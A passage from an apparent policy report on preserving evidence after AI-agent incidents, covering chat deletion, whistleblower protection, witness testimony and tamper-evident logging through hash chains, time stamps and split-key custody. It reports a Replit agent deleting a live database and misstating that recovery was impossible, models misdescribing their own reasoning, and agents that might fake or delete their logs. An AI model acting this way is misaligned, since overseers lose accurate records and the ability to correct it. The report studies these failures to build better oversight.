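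The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A warning about MCAS survived only in a private exchange from November 2016, in which Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, told a colleague that the software was behaving badly in a simulator at low speed and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The FAA, which believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed conditions, left it out of its 2017 report on pilot training.

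Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, but the FAA and Congress did not get them until October, seven months after the second crash. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to a settlement of more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, the following year, after his lawyers argued that he had been complaining about a faulty simulator. Chat messages are useful for showing that somebody was worried, but they often leave out the context a court needs to work out what the person meant. A formal test report would have settled whether the fault was in the simulator or the software.

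### Messages that disappeared

Google automatically deleted staff chats after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. When Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google had to preserve evidence, but it let almost 360 employees decide for themselves which chats to keep. Bloomberg Law's *Google Violated Order to Save Evidence, Antitrust Judge Says* (2023) reported that Judge James Donato compared this to a "don't ask, don't tell" policy. The opposing lawyers noticed that chats were missing because Google had handed over so few.

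Donato concluded that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation and made it pay the costs of pursuing the matter, according to MLex's *Google sanctioned in US Play Store antitrust litigation* (2023). At trial, he told jurors they could assume that the lost chats, which nobody can recover, would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic, and a three-judge panel upheld the verdict on appeal in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025). Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* recounts that states suing Google in Texas go further, alleging that it had a policy of steering staff towards disappearing chats. The states cite an internal memo from 2008.

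The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also could not obtain some politicians' messages. Boris Johnson, the prime minister during the pandemic, could not supply about 5,000 WhatsApp messages from the first half of 2020, when his government imposed the first lockdown, and he told the inquiry he didn't know exactly why. Rishi Sunak, then the finance minister, had changed phones several times without backing up his messages. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, had deleted hers and said everything relevant was in the official record.

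The inquiry had asked for messages from fixed dates, so gaps were easy to spot, and other group members had kept copies. In one group chat that survived, a senior Scottish official reminded colleagues that the public could request the messages and pointed them to the button for clearing the chat. A company cannot count on other members' copies if its software deletes a conversation for everyone at once, as Google's did.

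### Whether people will simply write less

That Scottish official is good evidence for the main objection to this record-keeping, which is that people who expect strangers to read their words may stop writing them down, or may copy in a lawyer so that the company can withhold the message under *legal privilege*. Safety suffers if engineers stop emailing each other about their worries. In the Epic case, the Northern District of California (2024) considered evidence that Google employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed privilege to keep messages secret. Boisjoly reported that even after *Challenger*, Thiokol's managers and lawyers advised the engineers to answer investigators with only a yes or a no.

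Recording what people say can also make them less willing to disagree aloud. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a 2008 paper that committee members voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals after that decision.

Securities firms offer the longest test of record-keeping rules, because American brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years. People kept writing despite the rules. Barclays paid about $450 million in 2012 over the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, and much of the evidence was in messages that traders had sent on the bank's own systems. But some conversations moved to other channels. In 2021 JPMorgan's securities arm paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $125 million and admitted that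 staff, including supervisors responsible for preventing it, had discussed business on personal phones for years. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms over such lapses and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

The objection is partly right, because rules on keeping messages push some candid talk out of investigators' reach. Nobody can say how much, since an estimate would require the lost messages. A regulator that relied on chats alone would probably get less from AI developers than the SEC got from banks, because traders have to message each other to do their jobs, while two engineers at an AI company can discuss a worrying test over lunch.

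A duty to create specific records makes accountability depend much less on candour. An engineer who decides by phone to skip an approval step must still record the decision, and a missing record is itself a breach that an inspector can find before anyone dies. People may write vague entries, but the names, dates, test results and the rule set aside are hard to obscure without lying, and a false entry is more dangerous to its author than an awkward one.

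Objections need more protection than the rest of the page. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews and a senior manager must answer in writing. A similar channel at the deployer would have given the head of support a reply from someone other than the person who wanted the change. It would work only if staff trusted the company not to punish them for using it, and some would still need legal whistleblower protection.

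Courts have already limited how far legal privilege can cover safety work. In 1979 the House of Lords ordered British Railways to give a widow its internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The railway had prepared the report partly for its lawyers, but legal advice was not its dominant purpose. In 2020 an American judge ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the judge found that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. A law requiring decision records could apply the same reasoning in advance, so that investigators could always read the records and only the lawyers' advice stayed private.

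### When an AI system makes the decision

The hospital agent chose the fix on day 0 by itself. In such cases the human decisions are the instruction, the permission and any approval, and investigators need records of all three. Robinson explains that under the US Justice Department's memorandum of December 2026, prosecutors assess whether a company's records give a reliable account of human instructions, decisions and warnings as well as what the system did. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several companies' systems. The memorandum requires no particular method of record-keeping. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the memorandum warns that telling an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough by itself.

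Approvals are the weakest of the three. A technician who clears forty requests in a minute has approved them only in name, so the log should include what the screen displayed, how long it was open and whether the person looked at the details. The software should accept approvals only from a login that the agent can't use. In 2024 the Justice Department told prosecutors to consider whether companies were vulnerable to "false approvals and documentation generated by AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*.

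Officials also use AI to help them decide, and American agencies disagree about what to keep. The National Archives counts a prompt as a federal record only in certain circumstances, for example if staff saved it in an agency system and used it for official business. A log of everything staff type into an AI tool does not become a record merely because the agency keeps it. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), however, requires the owners of Army AI systems to retain prompts, outputs and feedback as official records. Ramzanali and Mullins argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026) that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use.

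Their concern would apply to the five health ministries. Suppose an official had asked a chatbot to compare three maintenance agents and bought the one it ranked first. Under a rule like the National Archives', the official would be the first to judge whether the ranking had influenced the purchase, and so whether to save the exchange. The Army's rule would produce a lot of trivial material, but it is the better choice for purchases that affect patients, because an inquiry could then check whether the official had told the chatbot that the agent would work on login systems.

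## Securing testimony from people

A complete decision record for day −44 would name the manager who agreed to drop the approval step, but it would leave out the manager's tone on the phone and whether the engineer felt free to refuse. Only the people involved can describe that kind of pressure. They can also explain what a document meant. For example, "fix verified" in the deployer's files might mean that somebody had tested the fix, or only that it had downloaded without errors. Some warnings are given only in speech, such as a technician's call to the support line that nobody noted down.

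People forget such things faster than they realise. The day after *Challenger* broke apart, the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students at Emory University how they had heard the news. When 44 of them answered the same questions more than two years later, a quarter got every main detail wrong, yet the students were on average quite sure of their answers. The delay before a trial over the hospital outage could easily be longer.

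### What to arrange in advance

Investigators first have to know whom to ask. A register of roles would list everyone who held a safety-related post, including contractors and suppliers' staff, with their dates in the post, what they could approve and who stood in for them. Most company directories show only current employees, so someone would have to save a copy every month.

After any near miss, the people involved should each write and sign a short account before they discuss it with each other. If the deployer had done this after the lockout on day −36, the families' lawyer would have had an account the engineer wrote before anyone had died, when there was less reason to distort it.

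Someone outside the team should also hold exit interviews with employees leaving safety-related jobs, asking which decisions they opposed, which problems remain open and where their files are. If the deployer's head of support had worried about login servers and resigned on day −20, the interview would have produced a dated warning while there was still time to act on it. Some departing employees will say nothing because they want good references, so a blank answer is weak evidence that they had no concerns.

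Witnesses abroad are harder to secure. In 2024 the Post Office Horizon inquiry wanted to question Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former general counsel. She had given a written statement, but she lived in Australia and declined to give oral evidence, and the inquiry had no power to make her. A court can ask a foreign court to question a witness, often under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, but this is slow and many countries have not joined the convention. Companies could reduce the problem by using employment and supply contracts to require cooperation with official inquiries, even after a person leaves. The company would pay for travel, an interpreter and an independent lawyer. In the hospital case, such a clause would matter most for the engineer, who might well be working in another country by the time a court wanted to ask about the phone call.

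### Agreements that silence employees

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

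Companies can also silence witnesses during an investigation. In 2015 the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 for making staff interviewed in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the warning had stopped from speaking. The SEC's rule, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, forbids such wording, so a regulator can enforce it before anyone has stayed silent.

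No equivalent federal law covered AI workers in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues point out that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them. The leading proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, extended to contractors.

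California's SB 53 already protects whistleblowers at *frontier developers*, companies that train models with extraordinary amounts of computing power. According to the text on FindLaw, these companies may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. These updates would give a later inquiry a dated record of who learned of a warning and what they did.

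An employee who claims that a company punished her for reporting has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Motives are hard to establish without a rule like this. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

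The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 are narrower than they look. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced who qualified, and a California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents can safely report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Nobody has clear protection for going public. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although employees can also sue.

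SB 53 would have done little in the hospital case. The outage killed or badly injured 71 people, more than the threshold of 50, but a badly chosen security fix doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition covers only help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out unsupervised, and escape from human control. Even if the fix had qualified, the section wouldn't have covered the deployer's staff, because their company didn't train the model.

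European protection is broader. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some countries may be late in applying it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Employees cannot sign these rights away, and someone who follows the reporting rules is not liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement if they had good reason to think the disclosure necessary. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets officials put follow-up questions to witnesses who remain anonymous.

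An engineer in San Francisco would gain much less from the directive. Its protection is enforceable for employees whose contracts come under EU law (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also promised not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

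### Protection in accident investigations

Whistleblower laws protect people who come forward. Investigators also need testimony from people who are reluctant to talk, such as an engineer who removed an approval step. Accident investigators persuade them by promising to limit how others can use what they say.

Annex 13 bars governments from releasing witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and private medical details for purposes other than accident investigation. An authority may still allow release if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations (Desjardin, 2020, *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*). Many countries have not written this into their laws. Desjardin put worldwide compliance with the rule on cockpit recordings at about 49% in October 2020.

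The U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* restricts lawyers' access to any part of a cockpit transcript that the NTSB has not published, though a judge can order its release if a fair trial requires it. The same section bars the use of the board's reports in damages suits. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) clarifies that this ban covers only the report containing the board's conclusions, so families can still use the factual reports that NTSB staff compile.

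The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Investigation* (2003) explains that people who have made mistakes, or know of other people's negligence, often fear dismissal or prosecution if they speak. The board therefore took confidential statements that were not under oath. Witnesses signed the transcripts to confirm their accuracy, and only the 13 board members and a few staff could read them. The board left it to NASA and Congress to decide who was personally responsible, but promised to tell them if it found evidence of a crime or wilful negligence.

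Under this policy, the public would never hear directly from the managers who decided how to respond to the foam that struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Robert Hotz, a member of the *Challenger* commission, said that "secret testimony is bullshit in an accident investigation." The Federation of American Scientists (2003) called the policy a retreat from that commission, which had questioned officials in public and under oath.

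The *Columbia* board's chairman, Harold Gehman, had already defended the policy in April 2003, saying that witnesses would reveal things in private they would never say in public. He told reporters that if someone said a meeting had been a sham, the board would corroborate the claim before publishing it (Spaceflight Now, *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public*, 2003). This answers much of Hotz's objection, but it works only when there is other evidence to support the statement. If the deployer's engineer said in confidence that the manager had laughed off the risk to login servers, and there was no note and no third person on the call, the claim would stay out of the report.

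Confidentiality can also shrink after witnesses have spoken. When Gehman declined to share the testimony, members of Congress objected and negotiated an agreement that gave the leaders of two committees full access to about 200 interviews and let them extend access to other members (SpaceNews, *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board*). An AI investigation board should settle in advance who can read its interviews, because future witnesses will be more guarded if a promise of confidentiality changes under political pressure.

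### Amnesty in South Africa

The South African commission offered suspects amnesty, which was much more than confidentiality. Anyone who had committed a crime with a political objective during the conflict could apply, and had to give a full and truthful account of it under oath. A successful applicant was free of all criminal and civil liability for the incident (Truth and Reconciliation Commission, 2003). Organisations could not apply, but the release also covered any employer that would have been legally liable for the applicant's acts.

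About one in eight amnesty applications succeeded. USIP's *Truth Commission* (1995) counts 7,112 applications. The Amnesty Committee granted 849 and refused 5,392, and the rest were withdrawn. Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty* gives slightly higher totals for March 2001, with 913 granted and 5,457 refused. Many of those refused were ordinary prisoners whose crimes had no political motive.

Fear of prosecution was a major reason people applied for amnesty. The first agents of the state to apply were five members of a Security Branch unit in the Northern Transvaal, who rushed forward to escape prosecution, according to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business*. Thirty members of the unit eventually applied over crimes that included 45 murders. But the Los Angeles Times' *Deadline in S. Africa Spurs Amnesty Pleas* reported that only a handful of members of the former white government applied.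 People who doubted that anyone could convict them had little reason to confess, and the destruction of the security files must have encouraged that doubt.

The families of several murdered activists, including Steve Biko, who died after a severe police beating in 1977, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the amnesty because it took away their right to sue the killers and see them tried. The court dismissed the case in July 1996, partly because the truth might never come out without an amnesty. Biko's widow, Ntsiki, said she was "very frustrated", according to The Independent's *Victims of apartheid lose right to put killers on trial*. The committee later refused amnesty to the policemen in Biko's case, having heard no confession it believed, and in 2003 prosecutors decided not to charge them.

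Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired the commission, defended the bargain on practical grounds, writing that most trials would probably have ended in acquittal because the only witnesses were fellow conspirators. That argument is persuasive for secret police killings but much weaker for an AI disaster, where logs and decision records could be enough to convict someone without a confession. Copying the South African law would also let the deployer in the hospital case escape the families' lawsuit if the engineer confessed and received amnesty. A government that wanted confessions from individuals could leave the company's liability in place so that the families could still recover damages.

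### Compulsion and deals in criminal courts

Criminal courts can order a witness to testify and jail anyone who refuses. In most democracies people may still decline to give answers that would incriminate them. American prosecutors can overcome this with *use immunity*, a promise not to use the testimony, or anything it leads them to, against the witness. They can still charge the witness if they prove that all their evidence came from other sources. American companies have no right against self-incrimination, so they cannot withhold documents on that ground.

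In a plea agreement, a defendant admits guilt, usually hoping for a lighter sentence in return for helping with other cases. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the collapsed energy company Enron, pleaded guilty in 2004 and testified against his two former bosses two years later. Their lawyers attacked him as a liar, but the jury convicted both. The deployer's engineer could similarly testify against the manager, and a jury would want evidence besides the engineer's word.

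| Process | What the engineer would have to do | What the engineer would get | What it could cost the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Describe the phone call in a confidential interview | Limits on who can read or use the statement | Use of the statement in their lawsuit |
| Amnesty on the South African model | Confess fully under oath, probably in public | Freedom from prosecution and lawsuits | Their claims against the engineer and the deployer |
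| Criminal court | Testify against the manager | Immunity or a lighter sentence | Seeing the engineer punished in full |

### When one process spoils another

In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, immunity so that he would testify about secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors who were preparing to charge him sealed their evidence beforehand and avoided the televised hearings, but they could not shield every witness they needed from his testimony. A jury convicted him in 1989. An appeals court set the verdict aside because the trial witnesses might have drawn on what they had heard him say, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1991.

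Conflict can also arise when police want accident investigators' evidence. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in England in 2015, killing 11 people, police asked the High Court for the investigators' material. The judge released cockpit film but not the pilot's statements, because releasing those would discourage other pilots from talking to investigators. A jury later acquitted the pilot. Recordings that exist whether or not anyone cooperates are easier to share than statements a witness gave in confidence. The same division would make sense in an AI law, with logs, snapshots and decision records going to every process and interview statements staying with the investigators who took them.

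Under the UK government's memorandum between accident investigators and prosecutors, investigators may be able to share factual information with other agencies on request if the law does not protect it. Prosecutors then carry out their own interviews, using their own staff.

In the hospital case, the safety investigators could interview people in the first weeks, while memories were fresh. Prosecutors would work separately, using the shared records, and put their evidence under a dated seal before anybody gave public testimony under immunity. Prosecutors in the five countries would need to consult one another first, because a promise of immunity from one country's prosecutor would not normally bind the other four.

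### Interviewing a preserved model

An investigator with a snapshot of the hospital agent could ask it why it installed the fix. The reply would read like testimony, but the weights don't store what happened on day 0. It would be a guess unless the model was given the transcript, in which case the model would read about its own actions and propose an explanation much as an outsider would.

Such explanations can be wrong even minutes after the event. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, then told him that it could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. Models also give poor accounts of their own calculations. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59 and explain its method. It described carrying the one, but its activations showed it combining a rough estimate of the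 total with an exact calculation of the last digit. In a later experiment they planted concepts in models' activations and asked whether the models noticed anything. The best model detected the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator would still need a way to tell which reports were accurate.

Unlike a witness, a model does not swear an oath, risk prison for lying or answer questions about events it remembers. American evidence rules treat a statement as something a person makes, so a judge would probably regard the model's answers as machine output and ask how the expert had obtained them, as with any other replay.

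Investigators should therefore run the interview as an experiment. They could give the model the supplier's notes on the fix and ask 200 times, in neutral words, whether the fix would affect login systems. If the model answered yes 190 times, the theory that the agent misread the notes would look much weaker. Questions about motive need a control, since a model asked "Why did you ignore the warning?" may give a reason only because the question implies there was one. Investigators could ask the same question about an altered transcript in which the agent obeyed the warning. If the model gave a reason there too, its explanation of day 0 would be worthless as evidence.

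On the night of an incident, engineers will probably question the agent while its original session is still open. Those answers may be more useful than later ones because the session still contains what the agent had read. But every question lengthens the history and makes compaction happen sooner, so the engineers should copy the session first and question the copy.

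## Keeping the records intact and out of interested hands

In the hospital case, the deployer holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. Even if its transcripts had survived, the families' lawyers would want to know whether anyone had edited them, and an honest deployer would want to show that nobody had. Inexpensive, well-tested methods can do this, but they cover only part of what makes a record reliable.

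### Four properties of a reliable record

A record can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own safeguard:

| Property | Meaning | Failure in the hospital case | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every event that should have an entry has one | Nobody recorded the phone call on day −44 | Numbered entries; a second recorder |
| Accuracy at capture | The entry was true when the software wrote it | The agent might log a check it never made | Comparison with an independent record |
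| No later change | The entry is still as the software wrote it | An engineer removed rows from the spreadsheet | Hash chain; write-once storage |
| Availability | Investigators can obtain the record and read it | The system erased the transcripts after 30 days | Copies elsewhere; a legal right to them |

The Post Office's Horizon system had safeguards against later changes and still produced an incomplete record. Jenkins explained in *Report on Horizon Data Integrity* that transaction records were numbered in sequence and that a separately held checksum sealed the audit data. In March 2008 a subpostmaster reported missing transactions, and Fujitsu staff reinserted them remotely a month later. The audit data that Fujitsu later supplied for an appeal did not show the reinserted transactions. A Fujitsu witness told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the month's delay had caused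 the omission. According to The Independent, he thought it "highly likely" that the error would have stayed hidden if the subpostmaster had not produced a separate report on giro cheques.

### How a hash chain works

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short value, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 64 characters. It is designed so that nobody can find a second text with the same hash in any practical amount of time.

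In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, counts A as 1, B as 2 and so on, and adds up the letters in the entry. It then adds seven times the previous hash and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Letter total | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
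| 1. READ NOTES | 101 | 0 × 7 + 101 = 101 | 101 |
| 2. WARNING SEEN | 129 | 101 × 7 + 129 = 836 | 836 |
| 3. FIX INSTALLED | 135 | 836 × 7 + 135 = 5,987 | 987 |

If someone at the deployer later changes entry 2 to NO WARNING, whose letters total 115, an investigator who repeats the calculation gets 101 × 7 + 115 = 822. The stored hash is 836, so the check fails. If the person also replaces 836 with 822, the calculation for entry 3 gives 889, which doesn't match that entry's stored hash.

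Anyone who controls the whole file could recalculate every hash after the change. The new chain would end in 889 and pass the check, so the investigator needs a copy of the original final hash, 987, from someone else. The last entry is also weakly protected because no later hash depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test that edited a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the edits and missed the one to the final entry.

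### Daily values, time stamps and write-once storage

The remedy is to give the latest hash to people outside the company. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to prove a document existed before a certain moment, someone must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. The company Surety, on its page *Our Technology*, describes publishing a weekly summary hash in *The New York Times*. The deployer could email each day's final hash, which is 32 bytes long and contains no patient details, to all forty hospitals. Anyone trying to change the log unnoticed would then also have to change the emails held by all forty.

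A day's log may contain a million entries, and an investigator may be entitled to see only one. The software can therefore hash the entries in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one value remains. To prove that an entry was included in that day's value, the deployer hands over the entry and about 20 hashes, and the rest of the log stays private.

A *trusted time stamp* does a similar job for a single document. The company sends the document's hash to an outside authority, which adds the time and signs the result. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that adds such a stamp to the sealed record of each agent run. If the deployer had obtained one for a decision record on day −44, the stamp would show that the page was written before the outage. The cryptographic method behind a stamp can become unsafe over time, so records kept for ten years may need new stamps. According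 to a page archived by DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University, the owner should stamp the document and its old certificate together before the old method becomes unsafe.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain when disputing parties have not agreed on a time-stamp authority beforehand, because anyone can check a value there without trusting either side. They put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries, with one value published for every 100 entries. Parties that already deal with each other, such as the deployer and its hospitals, could use a time-stamp authority more cheaply. With either method, someone could still rewrite entries made since the last published value, so publishing a value hourly is better than publishing one daily.

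A hash chain can reveal that somebody destroyed an entry, but it cannot restore the entry. *Write-once storage* prevents the loss by blocking changes to a file or its deletion until a set date. American securities brokers that kept electronic records had to use it until the rule changes described in the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), which also allow a system that logs every change and can recreate the original. According to the law firm Davis Polk, brokers had long seen write-once storage as an unnecessary expense. The expense is easier to justify for an AI agent's logs, because the agent might delete them.

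Write-once storage conflicts with privacy law when a company has to delete a patient's data. The company can encrypt each run under a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying the key satisfies European law depends on the circumstances.

### What these methods do not prove

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the records kept by a coding agent's scaffold, then made the scaffold write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain correctly passed the check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the entries after the scaffold wrote them. Sealing records can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written.

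An event that was never recorded leaves no trace in the chain. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, without interfering with it. When a model sent several commands in one reply, the software refused it and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. Refusals of this or a similar kind occurred in 19 of 28 runs.

If entries are numbered, one that disappears later leaves a visible gap, such as a jump from 16 to 18. Numbering does not reveal events that the software never numbered, or the loss of the newest entries. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, repeatedly crashed a database that confirmed each record before saving it to disk. Seven decisions vanished over five runs, but every chain still passed the check, and the surviving entries ran from 1 upwards without a gap.

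Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that sealing a company's own log cannot show that the log is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the auditor has only the company's log. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails and a person approved both. In another, it also sent a third that nobody approved, and the log omits it. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who would confirm the claim in the first would also wrongly confirm it in the second. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one email that the agent definitely sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

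### The recorder belongs outside the system

The recorder for an AI agent should be outside the agent's control, so that the agent cannot change, pause or delete the record. Preferably, the scaffold should not be able to either. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes (2026)* extends the point to companies, because an append-only log that the operator runs still requires people to trust the operator.

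Dai and colleagues tested the rule by keeping a second record, outside the scaffold, of what passed between the scaffold and the model and what the scaffold did to its surroundings. Software compared the two records in both directions. It reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test without the second record, the best AI reader spotted about half of the alterations, and a panel of people spotted 37%. In the OpenAI case, some transcripts contained false entries, but the investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not see agents succeed in editing the source copy.

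Each hospital could route every command from the agent through its own gateway. The gateway would record the command, the time and the agent's identity, and the deployer's log would hold the written reasoning. If the gateway listed 42 commands one night and the deployer's log listed 41, someone could look into it the next morning. The gateway has to record identity because the extra command might not be the agent's. In an invented example by Zhao, a company's log shows three emails and the mail gateway shows four, but a person might have sent the fourth from the same account. The gateway would record only the commands that pass through it, so the hospital's servers would have to refuse any others.

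The record of an approval can also be saved before the agent acts. Shaw tested a service that approves an agent's actions only after it has saved a record of the approval. Over 70 runs, with crashes, network failures and full disks, no client received an approval that had not been recorded. The records do not prove that every approved action took place, because some approvals arrived too late or not at all. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and on a laptop the service handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer. If the hospital agent took 50 actions in each of its two million runs a year, it would need about three decisions a second on average.

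An agent that stops whenever its recorder fails might delay an urgent security fix. Shaw describes a setting for low-risk work that lets the action proceed and permanently marks the gap in the record. For an agent that can shut down the login systems of forty hospitals, stopping is the better default, since a technician can install an urgent fix by hand.

### Who should hold the copies

In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre affected 647 computer systems and destroyed 96, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. The losses included a drive holding 858 terabytes of officials' work files. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reported that the files would be hard to recover because nobody had backed them up. The drive was allegedly too big to back up. At the archive prices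 assumed earlier for logs, a second copy would have cost about $10,000 a year.

An agent could also shut down the servers that hold its logs, so at least one copy should be at another site and offline. There are four main candidates to hold it:

| Custodian | Theft risk | Trade secrets | Independence | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | No additional target | Stay inside the company | Weakest, since it may be a defendant | Poor if the company fails or loses its sites |
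| Escrow agent | One more target, perhaps holding many companies' records | Protected by contract | Moderate, since the company usually pays | Good, unless the agent fails too |
| Regulator | One more target, and governments also suffer break-ins | Protected by law, with exceptions | Strong, unless the inquiry covers the regulator | Good, but exposed to political change |
| Several jurisdictions with split keys | Low, since a thief needs several parts of the key | Protected unless enough holders cooperate | Strongest | Strong, but access is slow |

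An *escrow agent* is a neutral company that holds something for other parties and releases it on agreed conditions. With *split keys*, the files are encrypted and each custodian holds one part of the key. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key can be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each custodian receives one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. With a curve that takes three points to determine, any three of five custodians can recover the key, but no two can.

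Suppose each of five custodians has a 10% chance of losing its part or refusing to hand it over. If the key needs all five parts, investigators can open the files only 59% of the time. If any three parts are enough, they can open them 99% of the time. A thief with a 5% chance of stealing each part would obtain three or more only about 0.1% of the time. These figures assume the custodians act independently. Five health ministries that had all bought the agent might prefer the files to stay locked, so courts or public auditors would be better choices.

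The encrypted files still need copies in more than one place, because splitting the keys does not protect the files from loss. Those copies must also survive the deployer's bankruptcy. Under SEC rules, a cloud company that holds a broker's records under the alternative arrangement must promise not to obstruct regulators or, if the broker fails, the trustee winding it up. An AI law could require the same promise from the deployer's cloud provider, which might otherwise delete the records once the deployer stopped paying its bills.

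No single custodian suits every record. The hashes contain no secrets, so regulators and customers can both keep copies. An escrow agent could hold encrypted logs. The developer's encrypted weights need a second copy elsewhere, with the key split between custodians. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should store from the part it should disclose, and warn that fear of exposing trade secrets can discourage reporting. Giving each log entry its own key limits that exposure, because an investigator who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys.

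### The first 72 hours

The hospital technician took 24 days to connect the outage with the agent. The procedure therefore has to start whenever a customer has a serious unexplained failure in systems the agent could change, even if nobody suspects the agent yet.

| When | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | Stop all automatic deletion and suspend the agent's power to make changes | The deployer's on-call manager, who also alerts the developer, cloud provider and hospitals |
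| Hours 1–4 | Copy the system prompt, settings, scaffold and any open agent sessions; save images of failed servers | Engineers at the deployer and hospitals |
| Hours 4–12 | Calculate a hash for every copy; send the list to a time-stamp authority and a regulator | Someone outside the engineering team |
| From the first copy onwards | Lock the originals; record who opens each copy, when and why | A named custodian |
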